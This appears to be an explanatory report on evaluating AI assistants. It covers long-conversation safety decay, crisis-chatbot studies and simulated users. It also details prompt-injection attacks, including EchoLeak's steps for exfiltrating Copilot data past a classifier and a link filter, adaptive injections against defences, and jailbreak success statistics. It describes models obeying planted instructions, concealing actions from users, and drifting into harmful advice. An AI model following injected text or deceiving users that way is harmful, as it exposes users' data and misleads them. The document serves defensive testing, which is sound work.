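The tester starts with a user profile. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) validates a suicide-risk test called VERA-MH, using ten profiles written by clinicians. Each has a level of risk, from none to immediate, and a style of disclosure, because some people state a danger openly while others only hint at it. Profiles with no risk are also useful, because an assistant fails if it offers a crisis hotline to users who are only complaining about a fee. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test's design, explains that its developers limited it to suicidal thoughts so they could set clearer expectations for each reply.

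The next step is to choose the user's goal, which should be something a customer would want, such as finding out whether they can pay the rent on Friday. A goal like getting the assistant to promise a refund belongs in an attack test. The simulated user receives the profile, the goal and the conversation so far. It also needs instructions about when to reveal important facts, or it may include them all in its first message.

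The number of turns in a test conversation is partly a guess. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried conversations of 10 to 30 turns, found that most had converged by about turn 15, and settled on 20. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the conversations may have converged because the simulated users ran out of things to say, whereas real customers bring new problems.

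Checkpoints are fixed points in a conversation where the tester asks the same question, so that the answers can be compared. Asking it in a copy of the conversation is best, because otherwise the question and answer stay in the history and may change the rest of the conversation.

Scoring has to cover both single replies and the whole conversation, because reply-by-reply scoring misses some failures. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines these failures by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks a rule, every turn scores below the alarm threshold when judged alone, and at least one turn exceeds a threshold when judged with its history. The paper also recommends recording how many turns pass before a detector raises the alarm.

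Their paper also describes a problem with CoSafe, an existing set of test dialogues. All its unsafe conversations have three user turns and all its safe ones have one, so a program that only counted turns would classify them perfectly. The bank should therefore include harmless conversations of the same length as the risky ones.

The rule for combining scores also matters. Liao and colleagues count a chatbot as recognising the user's risk in a conversation if it did so in at least 60 per cent of its replies to risky messages, unless it missed a message about a suicide plan. They make this exception because an average could hide a single grave mistake.

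### Four sessions with a customer in debt

Suppose the invented bank's policy requires the assistant to offer the hardship team and a free debt-advice service whenever a customer says she cannot pay for essentials. The assistant must repeat the offer in each session until she accepts, and it must never promise a refund or suggest borrowing to cover a debt.

The simulated customer is a care worker who is £1,900 overdrawn and about to miss her rent. She is ashamed, mentions the worst facts last, and wants to get through the month without telling anyone. She has four ten-turn sessions, a week apart by the test system's clock. An invented run follows.

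| Session | What the assistant does | What the memory saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers the hardship team; she says she can't face a phone call tonight | "Customer does not want referrals" |
| 2 | Explains the overdraft fees, offers no referral, and mentions that the bank sometimes refunds fees | "Customer expects a fee refund" |
| 3 | Helps her plan the month around the refund | "Refund of £60 pending" |
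| 4 | Advises her to pay the rent from the overdraft, because the refund will cover the fee | "Rent plan agreed" |

Each session follows fairly naturally from the notes before it. A judge that scored each reply separately might flag only the advice in session 4, when the customer would already be deeper in debt. With the full record and the written policy, the judge could trace the first departure from the policy to session 2, when the assistant stopped offering help.

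At the end of each session, the tester copies the product's state and asks the copy, "I can't cover the rent. What should I do?" The four answers show how much the advice has changed. To find the cause, she repeats session 4 with the saved notes, with no notes, and with notes she has corrected by hand. Suppose the assistant recommends the overdraft in 9 of 20 runs with the saved notes and in 1 of 20 in each of the other two conditions. The false notes would then be the likely cause, and a longer system prompt would be the wrong fix. If the assistant gave the bad advice about equally often in all three conditions, the memory would probably not be the cause.

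The bank could make the memory save dated quotations instead of conclusions, so that "can't face a phone call tonight" does not become a permanent preference. The assistant should look up refunds in the account system, and ordinary code could trigger the referral. The faulty notes and the opening message of session 4 make a good regression test. An algorithmic red team that wipes the memory between attempts would miss this fault.

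### OpenAI's account of its own long chats

The best-known admission by a developer that safeguards weaken is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which says that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade". That wording is loose, because a conversation does not normally alter the model's weights, though it can weaken the training's influence on the next reply. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) adds that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations makes consistent safeguards harder to maintain.

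In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The new version reached users on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses rose from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide and from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional dependence. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39 to 52 per cent fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

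OpenAI also described the updated model as more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, harder conversations. As with Cisco's rates, it matters whether the percentage is of conversations or of single replies. If each reply independently had a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable, only about 36 per cent of twenty-turn conversations would have no unacceptable replies.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes aimed at risk that emerges over time. According to the aggregator NeuronFeed, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise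 from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

The system also writes safety summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary of someone's state of mind could distort later replies in much the same way as the bank's false note about a refund. OpenAI ran these evaluations itself, so outside tests would be valuable.

Such tests should use the product itself where possible. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT may switch to another model for individual messages in a sensitive conversation. A tester who connects directly to a single model would not see what the user sees.

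### Petri and automated auditing

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates long conversations. An auditor model plays the user, following written instructions and adapting to the target model's replies. A judge model then scores the transcript.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used Petri to simulate 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, psychosis or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to nine models three times, which produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The judge rated each reply and each whole conversation on scales from 1 to 10.

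Ratings for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users prone to psychosis or mania. Some conversations got worse gradually, some went wrong almost immediately, and others recovered. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02.

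Claude models had also played the user and the judge, so the team retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.90. The researchers conclude that bias towards related models does not explain Sonnet's lead, but they compared this score with GPT-5's result from the original audit. Retesting several models with GPT-5 in both roles would have been more convincing.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also investigated what drives the escalation. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one also improved the next reply. The model's earlier replies therefore affect its later ones, but correcting a single message will not reliably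 make the rest of the conversation safe.

The main difficulty is that the auditor was told to provoke safety failures while staying in character, so it could not openly ask for self-harm instructions. The conversation also ended once the auditor decided that it had found a weakness. The results are a good guide to which situations to examine, but they do not estimate how often real users would meet these failures. The bank could instruct Petri's auditor to pursue the customer's goal instead and continue for a fixed number of turns.

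### Crisis conversations with current products

Liao and colleagues, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested public chatbots through their ordinary interfaces. Some were companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. A model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, with either suicidal thoughts or a suicide plan. The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns, 120 for each product or character. Another model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care.

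| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful-behaviour flags (%) |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5 |
| Replika | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0 |

Even the two best products had at least one flag in almost half of their conversations, 48.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 46.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok recognised the user's risk in 85 per cent of conversations, so its poor result came mostly from how it responded. Some products responded more safely to explicit suicide plans than to suicidal thoughts, while others responded less safely. The share of conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3 per cent for suicidal thoughts to 10.0 per cent for plans with GPT-5.5, but rose from 65 to 100 per cent with Grok.

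The differences between products are too large to dismiss, but the exact counts should be treated with caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not review the judge's verdicts. Two of them disagreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when the user had a plan. The researchers revised the rubric after the review. The figures are also totals for whole conversations, so they do not show whether replies got worse as a conversation went on.

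The study mentions a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide, and a BBC report in which mothers said chatbots had encouraged their sons to kill themselves. These are allegations, and a test with simulated users cannot establish what caused anyone's death.

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *K-Bench*. They tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 cases involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk, with up to 20 "talk turns" per conversation. The best configurations scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk. Almost all configurations did well on clinical judgement, where the average was 99.8. Scores varied much more on risk exploration, which means asking about matters such as how immediate the danger is and who could help. The average was 79.9 and the lowest 22.1.

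GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in K-Bench, 98.96, although nearly half of its conversations in Singapore's test were flagged for harmful behaviour. Both results could be right, because Vowels and colleagues mainly score how well a model follows good practice, while Liao and colleagues flag each harmful act. A conversation with one careless reply and nineteen good ones could therefore be flagged in Singapore's test and still score well in K-Bench. K-Bench also tested models directly instead of complete products. It didn't penalise a model for steps it had no time to reach, such as safety planning, so a slow conversation could still score well.

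Simple changes to the settings did not reliably help. In 61 matched comparisons, a therapeutic system prompt improved the risk score 24 times and lowered it 37 times. More reasoning lowered it in 21 of 30 comparisons. The average change was less than one point in both cases, but individual models' scores changed much more, so the bank would have to test its own configuration.

Newer models from several developers therefore seem much safer in conversations of this length, while the companion apps remain much less safe. There is far less evidence about longer use. None of these evaluations goes beyond 20 turns, whereas OpenAI's warning concerned many messages over a long period.

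### Do simulated users behave like people?

All these tests assume that a simulated user behaves enough like a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) checked this with 451 people and 31 simulators on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent completes tasks for a user. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did, so their ratings are a poor substitute for a customer survey.

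In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents succeeded at 45.2 per cent of tasks when working with real users in the United States. Simulations underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones, with an average difference of about 15 percentage points. The bank therefore can't correct its simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

These comparisons concern practical tasks, and evidence about people in distress is weaker. Vowels and colleagues compared the language of their simulated patients with 50 real conversations and found substantial overlap. But people at risk could not continue in the studies that supplied those conversations, so the comparison covers only patients without risk and doesn't show whether the simulated suicidal patients are realistic.

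Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate excerpts from their simulated conversations. The clinicians said 44 per cent read as genuine and another 36 per cent were broadly plausible. However, a plausible message is not necessarily what a real person would have written next, and small differences can accumulate over a long conversation. For example, a real customer may leave after one cold reply, while a simulated one might continue.

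Simulations are more trustworthy for comparing two versions of the assistant than for predicting how many customers will be harmed. Even the comparison can be wrong if one version handles impatient people badly and the simulated users are never impatient. Testers should use more than one simulator and write some user profiles that include short tempers, spelling mistakes and changes of mind.

### Field trials, experts and real logs

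A field trial shows what customers do with the advice. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate output from its later effects on people, and recommends field testing to find out the extent of failures in regular use. The bank might offer a new version to a small group of consenting customers, with staff ready to take over. It could then check how many contacted the hardship team or missed another payment. It would need a comparison group using the old version, because people in debt often miss payments whatever a chatbot tells them. A trial can harm its participants, so it should come after the simulated tests.

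Experts can play ordinary customers as well as attackers. An experienced debt adviser knows that people often hide a loan from a relative, or say "I'm sorting it out" when they have stopped opening letters. She could play such a customer for an hour and then explain which reply would have lost her trust. Another expert might judge the same conversation differently. When clinicians rated the severity of suicide risk in K-Bench transcripts, pairs of them gave the same rating only 65.7 per cent of the time. The bank should have several experts rate the difficult conversations separately before they discuss them.

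Real logs can show how often a problem occurs and how customers describe it. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and proposes this kind of review as a complement to testing before release. Ash has a separate guardrail that its developers trained on real use, so the results describe one specialised product and the people who choose it, and are a poor guide to, for example, how often customers mention self-harm to a bank's chatbot.

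Some failures are hard to spot in logs too, because a customer who closes the window in despair at turn four leaves a short, unremarkable transcript. The bank would also have to protect people who wrote about their debts and illnesses. It could remove names and account numbers, use a model to select relevant passages, and let a few trained reviewers read only those. Even without a name, though, a job, a village and an unusual debt may identify someone. If reviewers find a recurring pattern, such as customers who mention the rent only at the end, the bank can add it to a new simulated profile without copying anyone's story.

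## Prompt injection, where model faults and software faults meet

A customer can unknowingly bring an attack into a conversation if a dishonest merchant has planted a command in the description of her payment. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the model mistakenly follows the command and the software around it carries out the harmful action. A tester who examines only the model or only the software will miss part of the fault.

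### Why a model has no boundary between data and instructions

Developers can prevent SQL injection, to which NIST compares prompt injection, by keeping data out of the database command. Suppose the bank's website lets a customer search her payments by merchant name. A developer can build the command in two ways:

```
pasted:         SELECT * FROM payments WHERE merchant = '<customer's text>'
parameterised:  SELECT * FROM payments WHERE merchant = ?
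```

If a program pastes a customer's text into a database command as a name to look up, a quotation mark in the text can end the name early, and the database then reads the rest as part of the command. A parameterised query sends the command with a placeholder and the customer's text separately, so the database treats whatever she types as a name to look up. McKinsey's Lilli lacked this protection only for field names, and a developer could fix that flaw completely.

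In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C accepts that the two attacks look alike but calls the comparison dangerous. Unlike a database, a language model has no enforced separation between instructions and data, because all its input arrives as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts less authority, but no code enforces the marks. David C describes such measures as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that doesn't have one, and thinks there may never be a complete fix.

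David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only make an attack less likely and less damaging. He suggests that if the bank can't tolerate the remaining risk, this may be the wrong job for a model. His argument concerns current models, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart. Until one does, a tester who reports prompt injection as a bug awaiting a patch will mislead the client.

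### One injection through the bank assistant

Suppose a merchant charges £3 to a customer's card and, in the transaction description, writes an instruction to email her recent transactions to his address. When she asks the assistant what the £3 was for, the lookup tool returns the description, the model follows the instruction, and the email tool sends him her transactions. The assistant then tells her the payment was for parking.

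| Step | Who would notice the fault | What would stop the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool passes the merchant's text to the model | A penetration tester who lists every field that outsiders can write to | Ordinary code shows the description to the customer and keeps it from the model |
| The model obeys the text | An algorithmic red team that puts its prompts in payment descriptions | Training, marking and filters make this less likely but can't rule it out |
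| The email tool accepts a stranger's address | A penetration tester who calls the tool directly | The tool sends only to the address on the customer's record |
| The data leaves the bank | A penetration tester who checks what the mail server will send | The mail server refuses to send account data to unknown addresses |

The control in the first row is harder to apply than it looks, because the merchant also chose the business name that appears beside the payment. The bank would have to take names from a register it trusts.

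An algorithmic red team could easily miss the second step. If it enters its prompts through the chat box, it tests how the assistant treats a customer's text, which may differ from how it treats a tool's output. A judge that reads only the final reply, without the email tool's records, would pass the answer about parking.

Long-conversation testing doesn't appear in the table because a simulated customer normally doesn't plant injected text in her own payment records. It becomes necessary if the injected text can reach the assistant's memory. For example, a payment description might cause the model to record that the customer wants copies of her statements sent to a second address. No data leaves in that session, but when she asks for a statement weeks later, a copy goes to that address. To test for this, a tester could plant one such description before the first of several linked sessions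 and then let the simulated customer behave normally.

Each fault can also look minor to the person who finds it. The penetration tester may rate the fault in the email tool as low severity because only the assistant can call the tool. The red team may have attacked a test copy with no email tool, and so report an odd reply that harmed nobody.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's confidential data. Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's email, files and chats. The researchers named the fault EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711.

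*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. The attacker's email worded its instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot's search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image in its reply.

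Two more safeguards should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot's software removed outside links and images from replies, but not those written in a less common format. The page also had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. That list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the attacker could route the data through it. The browser loaded the image automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything.

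The only part of the attack specific to AI was that the model followed the injected instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classifies the final step as server-side request forgery, the kind of fault that Microsoft's testers had found in a video application. A penetration tester could have looked for both software faults without using the model, by giving the page fixed replies that contained images in every format it accepts. But the tester might not have thought them urgent, because outsiders had no way to write Copilot's replies before prompt injection.

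INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the fault a CVSS score of 9.3 ("critical"). It classifies the fault as command injection, a category David C wants to keep separate from prompt injection. The attack could work only if Copilot retrieved the email, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered many workplace subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

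Microsoft fully fixed the fault on its servers in May 2025, about four months after the researchers reported it, and the details became public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the fault in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used, but Aim sold protection against this kind of attack. Ravia's claim is too broad. The software developer Simon Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. It is more plausible that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a major product to need no click and to reach any data in the model's context.

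Willison calls the combination that makes such theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The bank assistant has all three because it can read the customer's records, it reads payment descriptions that an attacker may have written, and it can send email.

### What happens when the attack adapts to the defence

EchoLeak got past a classifier because its discoverers wrote the email to evade it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such adaptation makes. It paired 57 banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks with attackers' goals, such as redirecting a payment, to produce 389 cases. The tasks came from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used.

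The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard template. For the adapted attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote new text over six rounds. It was not told which defence was in place, and its only feedback was how many times each earlier version had succeeded. Each text had to work against several user requests, since a real attacker can't know what the user will ask. The table gives results for seven of the eleven set-ups, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

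| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Fixed attack succeeded (%) | Adapted attack succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Reminder | Warns the model not to follow instructions in tool results | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| DataFilter | A second model removes injected instructions | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| PIGuard | A classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
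| Progent | Rules derived from the user's request limit tool calls | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| ROPE | Code blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted text | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL | One model plans from the user's request alone, and code checks where each value came from | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A tester who used only the fixed attack would rank PIGuard joint first. On the banking tasks alone, the adapted attack raised PIGuard's failure rate from zero to 56.3 per cent. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker's text was an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number. PIGuard found no sentence that resembled an instruction, so it deleted nothing. A human clerk might well have paid the bill too. Checking the payee against the customer's known suppliers would be a better defence than improving the search for instructions.

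The adapted attack did worse than the fixed one in a few rows because Ma and colleagues required every text to be new. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the fairer one.

With PIGuard in place, the adapted attack succeeded more often when the user's request was vaguer. Its success rate was 17.3 per cent when the user specified everything, 31.1 per cent when a document supplied a detail such as the amount, and 54.2 per cent when the document determined the action itself. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but it makes sense, because a customer who uploads a letter and asks the bank assistant to deal with it gives an attacker more influence over what the assistant does than one who tells it to dispute a particular payment.

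These results come from single runs, and four of the six researchers also developed ROPE, so its good score needs an outside check. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model. With no defence, the adapted attack succeeded in 8.7 per cent of cases against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. These low rates are encouraging, but six rounds is a short search. The longer search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded far more often against GPT-5 Mini, though the model and the mix of tasks differed.

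People can find injections that succeed against stronger models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

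The success rate of half a per cent is low partly because the denominator includes every draft that a participant tried. Participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, they had advantages that the dishonest merchant lacks, since they could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they needed.

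Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others, while none that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. If the bank's assistant runs on a strong model, testing it with stored attacks that worked on weaker models will therefore make it look safer than it is.

### Hardening the model or limiting its tools

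Many developers use training, stricter instructions, markers around untrusted text, and filters to try to make the model harder to fool. *INFUSE* (2026) gives this approach some support. In 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, hardened instructions were the most effective single defence tested, although their effect on usefulness varied between models. Greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. Even the most effective defence in a comparison can be weak. The reminder in Ma and colleagues' test left GPT-4o-mini failing about 40 per cent of the time.

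Critics of hardening tend to overlook that it can prevent harm that involves no tool. For example, a description could persuade the assistant to tell a customer that a fraudulent payment is genuine, and restricting the email tool would not prevent this.

The alternative is to assume that somebody will fool the model and to limit what it can then do. David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that ordinary code enforces. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the merchant's description, the bank assistant could do only what the merchant can do, which doesn't include requesting a customer's transactions.

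Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from opening a dispute about any payment whose description it had read, and opening such disputes is a large part of its job. The bank could divide the work between two models. The first would have no tools and would read the description, then choose a category, such as "parking" or "subscription", from a fixed list. The second would have the tools but see only the category. The merchant could still cause the first model to choose the wrong category, but his text would no longer reach the second.

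Such limits can make an agent much less useful. CaMeL cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7 to 26.3 per cent. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but cut it from 46.7 to 6.7 per cent on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The bank's case is easier because its assistant has only a few tools, and a developer could write the rules for each by hand.

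Restricting which tools the model may use is also not enough, and the rules have to cover the values it passes to those tools as well. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases, and many of the attacks left the user's task alone but corrupted the information the agent relied on. Attacks succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time with no defence. A policy on tool use reduced this only slightly, to 15.4 per cent, because the agent generally called the expected tools with the wrong values. In the bank's case, the assistant would open a dispute, as the customer had asked, but against the wrong payment.

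The two approaches are compatible. Microsoft (2025) lists hardened prompts and detection alongside user consent and fixed blocks on known ways of stealing data and, in separate guidance, advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable. But limits are software and have to be tested, since EchoLeak got past fixed blocks as well as a classifier.

If the bank relies on the model to resist injected instructions, the tester has to estimate how often a determined attacker succeeds. She needs an attack that adapts to the bank's defences, malicious text placed where an outsider could put it, and a count of the ordinary requests that still work with those defences in place. She can't prove that the attacker's success rate is zero, and her estimate is no longer valid once the supplier changes the model.

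If the bank relies on limits, the tester can replace the model with a short program that sends the worst requests a fooled model could write, such as an email to a stranger or a dispute over another customer's payment. The software should refuse them all, and a single acceptance proves a fault. The result still holds if the bank changes the model, but adding a tool might invalidate it. With a tool for updating contact details, for example, a fooled model could change the address on a customer's record and then send the customer's transactions there. Each request would pass its own check, so the tester has to try sequences as well as single requests.

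For irreversible actions the bank should rely on limits, because even a low success rate is enough for a patient attacker. The tester can then use her adaptive attacks to test what a fooled model could still do within those limits, such as opening an unwanted dispute or lying about a payment. She should also check whether the model writes the confirmation screen. If it does, the customer may approve an email to a stranger thinking it is a parking receipt, so ordinary code should display the real recipient.

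The same attacks can test the bank's monitoring. David C expects attackers to need several tries and recommends watching for failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack before it succeeds. The tester's failed calls will appear in the bank's logs, so she can ask afterwards whether anyone noticed them.

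## How far a test result can be trusted

One altered request proved the fault in the invented bank's search index, and a single successful jailbreak likewise proves that the model can produce a forbidden reply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and do not object to it, but their criticism concerns attack success rates (ASRs). An ASR of 3 per cent for the bank's assistant would depend on the prompts, the number of tries, the product's settings and the judge.

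### What a count of failures shows

Suppose the bank sends its assistant 300 hostile prompts, each in a new conversation, and none succeeds. If every prompt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 would fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate is about 1 per cent. At any higher rate, more than 95 per cent of such tests would produce at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same bound.

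Small tests leave much higher upper bounds on the failure rate. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes a jailbreak test with 25 cases. A model that passed all 25 could still have a failure rate as high as 11 per cent, although all nine models tested failed at least one case. Most of Conley and Chang's results for a single model and category of harm are based on five attacks each. A model that resisted all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

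Even if an attack succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, someone who can keep trying will probably get through. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95 per cent in 300.

That calculation assumes that every forbidden goal is equally easy to reach. An average of 1 per cent could also mean that one goal in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do, in which case retrying achieves nothing. A tester who sends each prompt only once can't tell these cases apart. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two old Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 49 combinations of settings. The success rate per try stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because many prompts that almost never worked at low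 temperatures worked occasionally at higher ones. The bank should therefore repeat its tests at the temperature its customers get, and report how the successes are spread across prompts.

When a test does find failures, the usual 95 per cent interval for a rate p from n independent tries is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Claude Opus 4.5's single-prompt rate was 2.19 per cent over 2,006 prompts, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.74 per cent, with a margin of 0.7 points. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

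The interval accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were sampled. Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts that had worked well before, so the true rate for the attackers a bank faces could lie far outside it. Testing another 20,000 prompts chosen the same way would narrow the interval but not make it more relevant to the bank.

### Why turns are not separate tries

The turns of one conversation are not independent, because each reply depends on the ones before it. Suppose the bank runs six conversations of fifty turns and finds no failure. It has 300 clean turns but only six separate conversations, so the upper bound on the share of conversations that go wrong is 39 per cent.

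Attacks grouped within conversations cause a similar problem. Statisticians allow for it by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, two attacks in one conversation are no more alike than two from different conversations. If ρ is 1, they always have the same outcome. The interval widens by the square root of the factor.

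In Cisco's multi-turn test, m is about 4.8, and each model faced about 466 attacks on average. The table applies the formula to GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate of 24.68 per cent. The values of ρ are assumptions, since ρ can't be calculated from the published totals.

| Assumed ρ | Factor | Equivalent number of independent attacks | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 466 | ±3.9 |
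| 0.1 | 1.38 | 338 | ±4.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 218 | ±5.7 |
| 1 | 4.80 | 97 | ±8.6 |

Conley and Chang used the number of attacks as the sample size, which corresponds to the top row. This choice can change a conclusion. Nova 2 Lite had a multi-turn rate of 7.89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Mini 12.18 per cent, a gap of 4.3 points. The margin on that gap is about 3.8 points if the attacks are independent, but 5.6 points if ρ is 0.3, so Nova 2 Lite's lead might not be real. The gap between Nova 2 Lite and GPT-5.4 is much larger and would exceed its margin even if ρ were 1.

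A tester who has the transcripts does not have to guess ρ. She can draw whole conversations at random from her results, with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the rate varies. The same problem arises when prompts are repeated. Thirty prompts sent ten times each make 300 tries, but if ρ is 0.5, they give only about as much information as 55 independent tries.

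### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the judge is always right. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The observed rate mixes real failures with false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

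true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect.

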